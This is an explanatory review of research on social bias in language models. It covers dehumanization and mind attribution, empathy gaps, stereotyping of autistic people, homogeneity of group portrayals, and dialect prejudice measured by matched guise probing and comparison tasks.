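| White | 44% | 24% | +20 points |
| Black | 50% | 45% | +5 points |
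| Hispanic | 46% | 43% | +3 points |
| Asian | 28% | 24% | +4 points |

Which group the model appears to downgrade depends on the baseline. If the baseline is equal treatment, Black people did worst, though with so few profiles, only their difference from Asian people is larger than chance would easily produce. Compared with US statistics, the model clearly exaggerated only the share of White people who are lower-class.

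GPT-4o-mini made 80% of the people with supposedly White names Jewish, but none of those the prompt called White, so the names probably signalled more than race. The results for class also changed when the prompt stated the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 42% of Black people upper-class, compared with 8% of Asian people, and refused every request about White people. Command R+ made 90% of White people upper-class.

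Statistics are a reasonable baseline when a text is supposed to represent a population, such as the residents of a town in a realistic novel. But the researcher has to choose a country and a period, and matching the figures can reproduce existing inequality, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The *StereoTales* raters thought people on low incomes often have little education, but still considered the association harmful. Their answers were impressions, so they can't show whether the models exaggerated the association.

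Human writing is a better baseline for deciding whether models make bias worse. Wan and Chang conclude that models show more gender bias than people, but their figures clearly support this only for reviews of professors. Reviews of male professors were 1.9 points more agentic than reviews of female professors when students wrote them, and 6.6 to 11.5 points more agentic when models did. In biographies, the gap between men and women was 10.1 points in human writing and 8.5 to 10.9 points in the models' writing. For letters, Wan and Chang used another language model's writing as the baseline, because they couldn't find a large public collection of human-written ones.

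Even the biographies aren't directly comparable, because people were describing real careers, which may differ between men and women, while the models were inventing them. A fairer test would give human writers the same prompts. GPT-3.5's reviews also gave professors of both sexes much less agency than students' reviews did, which a comparison of men and women hides. About 34% of the sentences in GPT-3.5's reviews were agentic, compared with about 78% in the students'.

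For a reference letter, equal treatment is the most defensible baseline. If the city Dana and the country Dana have the same record, neither employment statistics nor the habits of human referees would justify writing that one set up the finance committee and the other helped set it up.

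## Do models grant some groups less mind, feeling or individuality?

A reference letter can give Dana full credit for founding the finance committee yet give no sign that she weighed a decision, had doubts or enjoyed the result. Psychologists who study dehumanization look for gaps of this kind. Vaes and others define dehumanization as seeing people as less than fully human, and treat it as a matter of degree. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of this research and stresses that people dehumanize someone when they credit that person with somewhat fewer human qualities than someone else, even if they don't believe the person is literally an animal or an object. People also dehumanize targets they like, such as sexualized women, so a friendly text could be dehumanizing too.

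### Animals, machines and minds

The psychologist Nick Haslam described two forms of dehumanization in 2006. In the animalistic form, observers liken people to animals or deny them what separates humans from animals, such as civility, rationality, moral sensibility and maturity. A text that says country people "go by instinct" leans towards this form. In the mechanistic form, observers liken people to machines or deny them emotion, warmth, openness and depth. A text that says city people "run like clockwork and feel nothing for their neighbours" leans towards this second form.

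Infrahumanization theory, which Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues proposed in 2000, holds that people credit their own group with more of the emotions that seem to need a human mind, such as remorse, nostalgia and hope, than other groups. People readily attribute simpler emotions, such as fear, anger and pleasure, even to animals. In a story, a country character might be furious or delighted, while only the character from the city feels remorse.

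Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) studied how people perceive minds in general and found two dimensions. One is the capacity to plan, remember, communicate and control oneself, which we call agency of mind to distinguish it from agentic wording. The other is experience, the capacity for pain, pleasure, hunger, fear and joy. According to the summary in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), people credited a typical human with plenty of both, a dog with much experience but little agency, and a robot with moderate agency but little experience. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), the robot's perceived agency fell between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its perceived experience was about that of a dead person.

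These dimensions roughly match Haslam's two forms. A description that removes someone's agency of mind leaves something like the dog, and one that removes experience leaves something like the robot. (Weisman and colleagues argue for three dimensions, which they call body, heart and mind.)

### Is it more than dislike?

Researchers usually measure dehumanization by asking how far a list of human qualities applies to a group. Over (2021) objected that these lists consist mostly of good qualities, although jealousy, dishonesty and disloyalty are just as human as warmth and reason. People who deny their rivals warmth but call them jealous and dishonest may simply dislike them. Enock and colleagues (2021) included both good and bad human traits in their studies and found no dehumanization of outgroups.

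Vaes replied in 2023 with new versions of some of Enock's studies. Participants rated how typical each trait was of a group and how human the trait was. If people see their ingroup as more human, the two ratings should correlate more strongly for the ingroup than for the outgroup. Vaes found this pattern even after accounting for ordinary prejudice. The reply is unlikely to end the dispute, because it covered only some of Enock's studies and came from a leading researcher in the field being criticized.

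Two studies of young children, described by Vaes and colleagues, give some independent support to the view that dehumanization is more than dislike. Children aged three to six liked outgroups less than their own group from early on, but only those who could already reason about other people's beliefs rated an outgroup as less human. If dehumanization were only dislike, the lower ratings should have appeared as early as the dislike did.

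The defenders also cite brain and face-perception experiments, which don't rely on lists of traits. Some test how sharply the brain distinguishes an outgroup member's face from a doll's. No comparable test exists for written text, so researchers who study language models have to work with words, where Over's objection is strongest.

They can meet it by counting unpleasant human feelings as well as pleasant ones. The table uses invented counts of emotion words in 100 stories about each group.

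| Emotion words | City characters | Country characters, if the stories show dislike | Country characters, if the stories show infrahumanization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and pleasant (joy, excitement) | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Simple and unpleasant (fear, rage) | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Complex and pleasant (hope, admiration) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Complex and unpleasant (remorse, jealousy) | 20 | 30 | 10 |

A researcher who counted only hope and admiration would get 10 in both country columns and couldn't tell dislike from infrahumanization. Also counting remorse and jealousy would distinguish the two, because dislike raises the number of those emotions and infrahumanization lowers it.

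Scores for some groups need extra care to interpret. Lists of human qualities often include being educated or rational, so children score lower than adults without anyone having dehumanized them. Vaes and colleagues add that simplifying something for a person who has trouble following it can be a sign of recognizing that person's humanity.

### Looking for minds in a text

In *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) drew on psychological research to measure dehumanization through wording. They chose four components that leave traces in text: negative evaluation of a group, denial of its agency, moral disgust, and comparison with vermin. They then applied the framework to *New York Times* coverage of LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015.

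The study used three measures of negative evaluation. The simplest gives each paragraph a kind of sentiment score, which would wrongly count "Thugs attacked Dana outside the library" as negative toward Dana because its words are grim. The second uses a lexicon of 900 verbs that records how a writer who uses each verb probably regards its subject and object. For "attack", the attacker scores −0.6 and the victim 0.23, so Dana gets a slightly positive rating.

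The third measure uses a word embedding, a kind of map of the vocabulary on which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. The researchers checked how pleasant the words nearest to a group's name were. The same sort of map can reveal metaphors and disgust, if a researcher measures how close the name lies to words such as "rat" and "infest", or "filthy" and "revolting". This can pick up an association that runs through thousands of articles even if no single sentence calls anyone a rat. (It is also a useful cross-check on judge models, which have trouble telling subtle dehumanization from other insults.)

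Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the newspaper's descriptions became more humanizing over the thirty years, but the word "homosexual" developed much stronger dehumanizing associations than "gay". Some of that difference may come from the newspaper's style rules. By 2013 it kept "homosexual" for references to sexual activity, clinical uses, quotations and paraphrases, so the word would have appeared more often in quoted speech. The label can still affect readers. In a 2012 survey that the researchers cite, people who read about "homosexual rights" were less supportive than people who read about "gay and lesbian rights", mainly because of respondents with authoritarian views. Tests of language models should therefore use several names for the same group.

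Over's objection applies squarely to negative evaluation, which is hard to tell from dislike. Denial of agency is closer to the heart of the theory. Mendelsohn and colleagues take from Tipler and Ruscher (2014) a division into three abilities, namely to feel, to act on one's surroundings, and to think and hold beliefs. Each has its own verbs, so a researcher can count them. Suppose a model writes these two openings:

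> Dana, who grew up in the city, suspected that the heating bill was wrong. She remembered last winter's figures, compared the two and decided to complain.

> Dana, who grew up in the countryside, opened the heating bill. She carried it to the treasurer's office and waited in the hall, cold and hungry.

Four verbs describe the city Dana's thinking (suspected, remembered, compared, decided), but none describe the country Dana's, although she acts and has two bodily feelings. The country Dana has experience but no mental agency, the profile people gave the dog.

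Very few studies directly measure how much mind language models attribute to human groups. Research on mind perception and AI nearly always measures how much mind people attribute to chatbots and robots. For now, the evidence comes from studies of related questions. Chat models tend to answer direct questions about groups carefully, so counting verbs of thinking in ordinary stories they write would probably reveal more than a questionnaire.

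### Weaker feelings for outsiders

The closest experiment is in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025). It used 6,050 short accounts in which people described an event that made them feel a particular emotion, such as sadness after dozens of job rejections. Each prompt gave a model the role of a perceiver ("You are a white person") and told it that the account came from an experiencer, who might be a White person, a Black person and so on. The model then rated how intensely the experiencer had felt the emotion, from 0 to 100.

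They did this for 18 terms covering four racial or ethnic groups, 21 nationalities and five religions, with every perceiver matched to every experiencer in the same category. With seven versions of the prompt, this came to about 37 million ratings per model. The result for each category is a single score:

empathy gap = average rating when perceiver and experiencer share a group − average rating when they don't

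The researchers first standardized the averages for each pair of identities, so a gap of 1 equals one standard deviation of those averages. The table gives the gaps with the basic prompt and the average gap over all prompts and categories.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion | Average, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
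| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 | 0.13 |

All the gaps with the basic prompt are larger than chance would easily produce, except those in the religion scores for Mistral and the larger Llama.

Standardized scores don't show the size of a gap in rating points. For Llama 3.1 8B, multiplying each gap by the standard deviation that Hou and colleagues report gives about 27 points for race (1.73 × 15.4), 29 for nationality and 37 for religion on a 100-point scale. These are very large differences for identical accounts. The other models' ratings varied much less from pair to pair, so a standardized gap of 1 represents far fewer points for those models.

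For nationality, the lowest average in Llama 3.1 8B came from a Palestinian perceiver and an Israeli experiencer, and a Ukrainian perceiver with a Russian experiencer gave a similar result. These pairings suggest that the gaps may arise because a model told to speak as a Palestinian, for example, predicts how such a person would react to an Israeli's troubles. Its answers would then reflect a sincere prediction of human bias, much as a model can describe a stereotype without endorsing it. Consistent with this, the nationality gap rose from 2.40 to as much as 3.78 when the prompt included an instruction to keep strictly to the role.

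Role-play doesn't fully justify the ratings, though, because the question was how strongly the experiencer felt, which doesn't depend on who is reading. The smaller Llama also predicted stronger feelings when the prompt called either person just "a person", so naming a group seems to have lowered its predictions. A test that never assigns the perceiver a group would better reflect ordinary use, because few users tell a chatbot which nationality to adopt.

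The experiment also does not test infrahumanization, which concerns the kind of emotion rather than its strength. The accounts cover guilt, shame and pride as well as fear and joy, so a simple next step would be to analyze the ratings separately for these two groups of emotions. All four models date from 2024, and the largest had almost no gap on average.

### Autism, robots and childlike adults

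Autistic people face both of Haslam's forms of dehumanization. Others call them robotic and unfeeling, and also deny them maturity by treating autistic adults as children. In *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), makers of human-like chatbots and robots described their products' failings in words that people also apply to autistic people, such as "too robotic" and lacking in warmth. Rizvi's dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), includes those interviews and also reviews studies of robots for autistic users. In those studies, the more human-like robots often had the role of a mentor, while the autistic person was treated as someone to diagnose or improve.

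*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that people who attribute human qualities to machines may come to see other people as machine-like. This is plausible, but it concerns people's views rather than models' outputs. Three studies bear on whether models themselves describe autistic people as less feeling or less mature.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared how far models and people accept myths about autism. People did better than the models on 18 items. The models rejected well-known biomedical myths well, but did much worse on myths about autistic people's social and emotional lives. This is the closest that research on models and autism comes to showing a direct denial of experience, although agreeing with a statement in a questionnaire is different from acting on it.

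In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas based on 12 stereotypes of autism to test the advice models give. One dilemma was whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, produced 120 variations of each dilemma and then gave advice on them, for a total of 345,000 responses.

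The researchers first had the imaginary user claim either the stereotyped trait or its opposite, to confirm that the trait changed the advice. Then they removed that claim and varied whether the user mentioned being autistic. If mentioning autism moved the advice in the same direction as claiming the trait, the model was treating the user as someone with that trait.

Four stereotypes about autistic people had this effect in most of the models: that they are introverted, dangerous, obsessive and uninterested in romance. The models disproportionately told autistic users to skip social events, avoid confrontations, stick with what they knew and stay home instead of going on dates. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic people. Some found such advice supportive, while others called it infantilizing or worried that it would keep people from the company they need.

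"Unemotional" was on the list of 12 but wasn't among the four that affected most models. The study therefore supports the picture of the overprotected adult better than that of the robot. But it tests emotion only weakly, because the dilemma was whether to comfort an anxious classmate or help with revision, and someone with strong feelings could choose either.

In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play four characters, one of them autistic, working together on a task. They ran 120 simulations and interviewed every character after each one. The model tended to make the non-autistic characters responsible for accommodating the autistic one, and described the autistic one as struggling and in need of understanding. Park and colleagues contrast this with the "double empathy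 problem", the idea that the difficulty is mutual because autistic and non-autistic people misread each other.

The autistic characters in these interviews had feelings but depended on others to manage their social lives, much as a child does. Autism was a prominent difference between the characters, though, so the model may have treated it as the point of the exercise. Adding a character who was shy or new to the team would show whether the model portrays autistic characters in particular as dependent, or any character the prompt singles out.

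### Words that set a group apart

A text can also deny a person individuality by describing them in terms that would fit anyone from the same group. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) developed a way to find such terms without a ready-made list of stereotypes. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since replaced, to write as imaginary people ("Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."). This produced 2,700 self-descriptions, 90 from each model for each of 15 combinations of race and gender.

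The method is based on markedness, an idea from linguistics. Speakers tend to mention a feature when it departs from what they assume, which is why "male nurse" is a more familiar phrase than "female nurse". The researchers took White people and men as the defaults, then looked for words that were unusually common in the texts about other groups.

To see how this works, suppose "humble" appears 40 times in 10,000 words by country characters and 5 times in 10,000 words by city characters. The odds of the word are 40 to 9,960 in the first set and 5 to 9,995 in the second. The difference between the logarithms of these odds is

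ln(40 ÷ 9,960) − ln(5 ÷ 9,995) = 2.08

Its standard error is about √(1/40 + 1/5) = 0.47, and dividing 2.08 by 0.47 gives a z-score of 4.4. The researchers kept words with a z-score above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. This example leaves out their adjustment for how common each word was in the whole collection. For a group such as Black women, a word had to pass the threshold in comparisons with both White people and men.

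Hardly any of the resulting words were unpleasant. On VADER's sentiment scale, which runs from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the texts averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. The models described Black women as strong and resilient, Latina women as vibrant and curvaceous, and Asian women as petite and delicate. "Culture", "heritage" and "proud" distinguished several non-White groups, and the words for nonbinary people were almost all about gender. The words that distinguished White characters mainly described their hair, skin and eyes. In stories by the same models, "martial arts" distinguished Asian characters, while the distinctive words for the default groups included "town" and "shop".

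Cheng and colleagues compared the self-descriptions with ones that people wrote from the same prompt. The models' texts contained more words from a published list of racial stereotypes than the human texts did, but only the flattering ones, such as "tall" and "athletic". The list was a poor measure of stereotyping, though, because GPT-3.5 used the words listed as Black stereotypes more often for White characters than for Black ones.

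"Marked Personas" describes some of the words about appearance in model-written self-descriptions as dehumanizing, and argues that these portraits define people by their group. The second claim is better supported. A prompt that names someone's race or gender and asks for a self-description invites some mention of that identity, but it doesn't require every nonbinary character to talk about gender norms. The characters do have feelings, though. In one of GPT-4's texts, a Black woman looks in the mirror and feels love and pride at hair passed down through generations. The text describes her inner life richly, but nearly all of it is about being a Black woman.

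Models can also mark people as different by nationality. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had three models complete sentences about a neighbour from each of 110 countries and regions. The models often called the neighbour's food, music or clothes "traditional" if the neighbour came from Asia, Eastern Europe, or an African or Islamic country. For several of these regions, nearly all of GPT-4's answers about clothing included "traditional" or the name of the culture. The models also explained unfamiliar things in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". The brackets are weak evidence of disrespect, because they may help an English reader. "Traditional" is stronger evidence, because it ties what a neighbour eats or wears today to the past. Such markers were rare for Latin American countries and common for Baltic ones, so the divide wasn't simply between the West and everyone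 else.

### When everyone in a group sounds alike

Distinctive words don't show how much the members of a group differ from one another. People tend to see outgroups as more uniform than their own group, and researchers have looked for the same tendency, called homogeneity bias, in models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025), a survey of the field, lists it as one of the three main things to look for in generated text, along with how characters are described and what stories are about. In the best-known study, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about White Americans.

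The usual measure converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the similarity of every pair. Three stories about country people make three pairs, and if their similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8. If stories about city people from the same prompt average 0.6, the model has portrayed country people as more alike than city people.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats this kind of sameness as a failure of fair representation that arises through either erasure, in which members of a group hardly appear unless a prompt asks for them, or stereotyping, in which they appear but are all portrayed the same way.

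*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from four models, including GPT-4, with those of 3,200 people in the United States. The people belonged to 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability, and answered questions about topics such as immigration and what life is like for someone like them. The models answered as members of the same groups, with 100 answers per group to each question. On four measures of variety, the models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group. The researchers also sorted the answers into five categories, and those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only about three.

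The models flattened White men along with everyone else, so this result isn't specific to marginalized groups. The models also misrepresented groups that aren't marginalized. The researchers tested whether the answers were closer to what a group's members say about themselves or to what outsiders say when imitating them. On the question about daily life, models playing a White person sounded more like the outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons, compared with 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a nonbinary person. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

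Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that rewards models for predicting likely text. That explanation is incomplete, because a model that predicted text perfectly would produce rare opinions as often as people write them. Chat training may add to the effect, since the two GPT models were especially flat. But it can't be the whole cause, because an open model trained on data without moralizing answers was also flatter than people. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

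Changing the prompt can help. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on the same 15 combinations of race and gender as *Marked Personas*. They signalled the group with a label ("a Hispanic woman"), a survey-style description or a name ("Ms. Garcia"). They also varied whether the model was given the role directly, wrote about someone else, or continued an interview in which the interviewee had already stated their race and gender.

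Overall, nonbinary characters had the most distinctive words and the least varied self-descriptions, while men's self-descriptions were the most varied. Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters also did worse than other racial groups. Models switched out of English in up to 10.5% of texts for Hispanic characters, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

Names and interviews produced the fewest distinctive words in all five models. Using names instead of labels also reduced the spread between groups in the number of distinctive words, by about 3 words in Llama 3.1 8B and 11 in Gemma 3 27B. Both methods generally made self-descriptions more varied, but less reliably in Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B, which were already the most stereotyped models. OLMo 2 7B, one of the smallest models, had the best results.

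A model may produce fewer stereotypes only because it failed to detect which group the prompt indicated. Some surnames that are common among Black Americans led models to write about people in France, including a history enthusiast from Paris called Mr. Jeanbaptiste. Lutz and colleagues also had the models answer opinion polls, which helps to check for this problem. In OLMo 2 7B, the distance between the model's answers and each group's real opinions fell from 0.14 to 0.12 when an interview stated the group in words, so the model had detected the group and represented it slightly better. With names, the distance stayed at 0.14 in every format. The evidence that the interview format reduces stereotyping is therefore stronger than the evidence for names, which may work partly by hiding the group.

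### Does flattening dehumanize?

People regard individuality as a human quality, and Haslam's mechanistic form of dehumanization includes the denial of depth. Haslam also holds that dehumanization requires a belief that groups have fixed natures, and uniform portraits of a group could encourage that belief. But the belief alone is not dehumanization. A reader could believe that all Jewish or all rural families are close-knit without thinking any less of their humanity.

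Vaes and colleagues argue that dehumanization is usually best understood by comparison with other people. By that standard, a model that portrays all 16 groups as equally uniform has dehumanized none of them in particular. The differences that Lee and Lutz found between groups come closer to dehumanization, because some groups are portrayed as more varied than others.

Similarity scores don't measure whether a model portrays a group's members as having minds, so researchers also need to count verbs of thinking and mentions of complex emotions. A hundred nearly identical stories about country people who are cold, hungry and never decide anything would deny them mind as well as variety. They would score about the same as a hundred nearly identical stories in which country people reflect, regret and change their minds, which would deny them only variety.

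Flattening does the most harm when a model applies a generalization about a group to a particular person. Wohn's autistic users hadn't said they disliked parties, yet the models became more likely to tell them to stay home. A stronger test would have the user say, "I'm autistic and I love parties", and compare the advice with that given to a user who says they love parties but doesn't mention autism. If the model still told the autistic user to stay home more often, missing information about whether that person liked parties couldn't explain the difference.

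## Does the way a person writes or speaks lower a model's opinion of them?

Most people never tell a chatbot their race, region or education, but the way they write can suggest all three. Suppose Dana, who lives in the country, writes to the library board, "Them figures ain't right." This makes the same point as "Those figures aren't right", so a reader who takes her less seriously is judging her by her dialect. A language model that screens applications or sorts complaints could judge thousands of people this way.

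### From matched voices to matched texts

Researchers have tested people for this kind of prejudice since 1960, when Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced the matched guise test in Montreal. Listeners heard recordings in French and English and rated each speaker's traits, unaware that the same bilingual people had recorded both versions. The test is based on the assumption that when the message is the same, a difference in ratings reflects the listener's attitude towards the speaker's group (*Aligning to What?*, 2025).

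Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, and called their version matched guise probing. They studied African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. In an experiment they cite, listeners who heard a Black speaker give an alibi thought the speaker more criminal, more working-class, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in African American English rather than standard American English.

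The researchers put a text into a prompt such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", then recorded the probability the model gave to each next word. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard counterpart began "I am so happy". No prompt mentioned race. Most of the comparisons used either 2,019 tweets in African American English paired with Standard English translations, or unmatched random samples of tweets in each dialect. Unmatched tweets are more realistic, since people who speak differently often talk about different things, but only matched pairs can isolate the effect of dialect. The two sets gave similar results, so the researchers averaged them.

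For matched pairs, the association between a trait and a dialect is

association score = average of ln(probability of the trait after the dialect text ÷ probability after the standard text)

The table works this out for the word "careless", using three invented remarks by Dana and invented probabilities.

| Dialect version | Standard version | "Careless" after dialect | "Careless" after standard | ln of the ratio |
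|---|---|---|---|---|
| Them figures ain't right. | Those figures aren't right. | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.69 |
| I done the sums twice. | I did the sums twice. | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 |
| We was over budget in May. | We were over budget in May. | 0.3% | 0.4% | −0.29 |

The score is (0.69 + 0 − 0.29) ÷ 3 = 0.13. A positive score means the word is more probable after the dialect than after standard English, and 0.13 means "careless" is about 14% more probable after Dana's dialect. The score compares each word only with itself, so rare and common words can be measured on the same scale. But a 14% increase raises a probability of 0.3% to only about 0.34%, so a model with this score would still hardly ever call Dana careless.

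### What models infer from African American English

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, all now old: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took their adjectives from a series of surveys, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked the words that best described various ethnic groups. They also ran the test with the words "Black" and "White" in place of the tweets, to see which adjectives the models associated with each race when the prompt named it. The table shows the top five adjectives for some of the results.

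| Source | Target | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, 1933 | African Americans | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans, 2012 | African Americans | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, race named | Black people | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, dialect only | Speakers of African American English | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
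| GPT-2, race named | Black people | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2, dialect only | Speakers of African American English | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |

The adjectives that GPT-2 and GPT-4 associated with African American English describe its speakers as low in both competence ("ignorant") and warmth ("rude", "suspicious"), so they fit contempt better than the pity that people often show towards nonstandard speech.

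GPT-4's adjectives for Black people were all favourable, but those for speakers of the dialect were all unfavourable. GPT-3.5 had the same gap. Its predecessor GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, had unfavourable adjectives for both groups. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for Black people rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of the dialect, it was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

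Models don't always produce compliments when the prompt names a race, as GPT-2's results show. *Aligning to What?* also reports negative favourability towards African Americans in every model it tested when the prompt named the group.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden stereotypes are more negative than any researchers have recorded in people, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds because the surveys of people measured something different. They asked which words best describe a group, whereas the association score picks out the words that most distinguish one dialect from another. A model could give "intelligent" a far higher probability than "lazy" for speakers of both dialects and still have "lazy" at the top of its list, because the small probability of "lazy" changed the most in proportion to its size. The gap between naming race and using dialect doesn't have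 this problem, since the researchers calculated both sides in the same way.

### Jobs and verdicts

The same method works for jobs if the researcher replaces the adjectives with occupations. The average score across 84 occupations was −0.046, so a typical job was about 4.5% less probable after African American English than after standard English. The jobs most strongly associated with standard English included professor, psychologist and economist. Those most strongly associated with African American English included cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian.

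Jobs with a higher association score also tended to have less prestige. An increase of 0.1 in the score went with a drop of about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale. The score accounted for only 19% of the variation in prestige, partly because entertainment jobs don't fit the pattern well.

The researchers then asked the models to decide imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The tweets came from the same collections and had nothing to do with any crime. Models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. The difference in convictions appeared in every model tested, and the difference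 in death sentences appeared in every model except T5.

No court works like this, and the researchers stress that they don't want one to. The trials are useful because a tweet about a bad dream gives no reason to convict anyone, so the evidence can't justify even a small difference between dialects. They also show that a slight shift in probability, which would seldom change a story, can decide close cases when a model must choose between two verdicts.

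### Sounding like a group and naming it

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that naming a dialect made models less careful. The opposite would be expected if models were careful only when a prompt names a group.

The researchers took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Ten models, including GPT-5 Mini and Llama 3.1 70B, then compared two writers. Some prompts included a passage by each writer, and others gave only a label, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect".

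In one task, the models wrote "A" or "B" after each of ten adjectives, with the same scoring from −1 to 1 that *MIST* used for pairs of names. All ten models associated dialect writers with negative traits. In surveys, Germans consider Bavarian and Saxon speakers friendlier than speakers of standard German, but the models matched dialect writers with words like "unfriendly" and "hostile".

In the other task, the models invented a profile for each writer and recommended something to each. At a career fair, for example, a model might send one writer to a stall hiring psychiatrists and the other to a stall hiring farmworkers. If it sent the dialect writer to the farmworkers' stall 75 times out of 100, it would score 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models followed the human stereotypes on every trait in this task, including friendliness, so they tended to pair the dialect writer with a "chatty"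 new colleague rather than a "distant" one. The models can therefore judge the same writer to be hostile in one task and sociable in the other, but they judge the writer to be less educated in both.

Some of these recommendations don't lower anyone's status. If a model suggests a house near open fields to someone who writes in Bavarian, it may be guessing that the writer comes from the countryside, where dialects are more common. It is much harder to justify recommending crop picking as a job for someone who wrote an encyclopedia article.

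Models showed more bias when told that a person spoke a dialect than when given a passage written in it. Bui and colleagues contrast this with the Hofmann study, in which naming the group produced less bias, but Hofmann's prompts named a race rather than a dialect. Developers have worked hard to stop chat models from insulting Black people, and may have paid little attention to speakers of Alemannic. A dialect's name also gives a model no other information about the person, whereas a passage shows that its writer can explain something.

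*Dialect vs Demographics* compared stated race with dialect more directly, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models completed 2,219 sentence openings from BOLD for six kinds of user. Three kinds said they were Black, White or Singaporean. The other three gave no background and wrote their instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

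When users said they were Black, the models refused more often and gave answers less similar to the original Wikipedia text. When the instruction was in dialect, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were slightly closer to the Wikipedia text than answers to instructions in standard English. The models became more cautious when users stated their race but not when dialect suggested it, which fits the gap Hofmann and colleagues found.

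Dialect users also received answers with more negative regard relative to the Wikipedia text, especially on politics and religion. This gap concerns regard for the people and ideas in the answer rather than for the user. One opening the models were asked to complete was "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and any honest completion will be negative. Part of the gap may therefore come from the models answering dialect users where they would have refused or softened the answer for others.

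The instructions also differed in both dialect and tone. The standard version was a plain request for a one-sentence response, while the African American English version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". A friendly opening might make a model respond more casually in any dialect. A standard version that began "Hey, I could use a hand with this" would have been a better match.

### Side-by-side comparison

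In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested whether dialect matters more when a model makes comparisons, as anyone choosing between applicants does. They used the same 2,019 matched tweets as Hofmann and colleagues, and had three models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, rate them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits in six opposed pairs, such as intelligence and stupidity, or politeness and rudeness. The models rated each tweet five times, either alone or next to its counterpart, and the researchers kept the most common score.

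Models rated the African American English tweets lower on intelligence, politeness and articulation, and higher on aggression, even when each prompt contained only one tweet. The differences were larger when the prompt contained both tweets, and largest when it named the dialects. As in the German study, the prompts named the dialect but not the speaker's race.

The researchers measured the size of each difference with Cohen's d:

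d = average difference between paired scores ÷ standard deviation of the differences

If standard tweets score 0.4 points higher for intelligence on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, d is 0.5. If the average stays at 0.4 but the standard deviation falls to 0.4, d doubles to 1. A higher d can therefore mean that the gap has become more consistent rather than larger. For an applicant who writes in the dialect, the gap's consistency may matter as much as its size, because a small disadvantage in every comparison can be worse than an occasional large one.

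Other versions of Llama showed less consistent amplification when the prompt didn't name the dialect, so the effect may not be general. People tend to balance their judgements when they compare two groups, but the models rated the dialect tweets lower on both intelligence and politeness, with no compensating praise.

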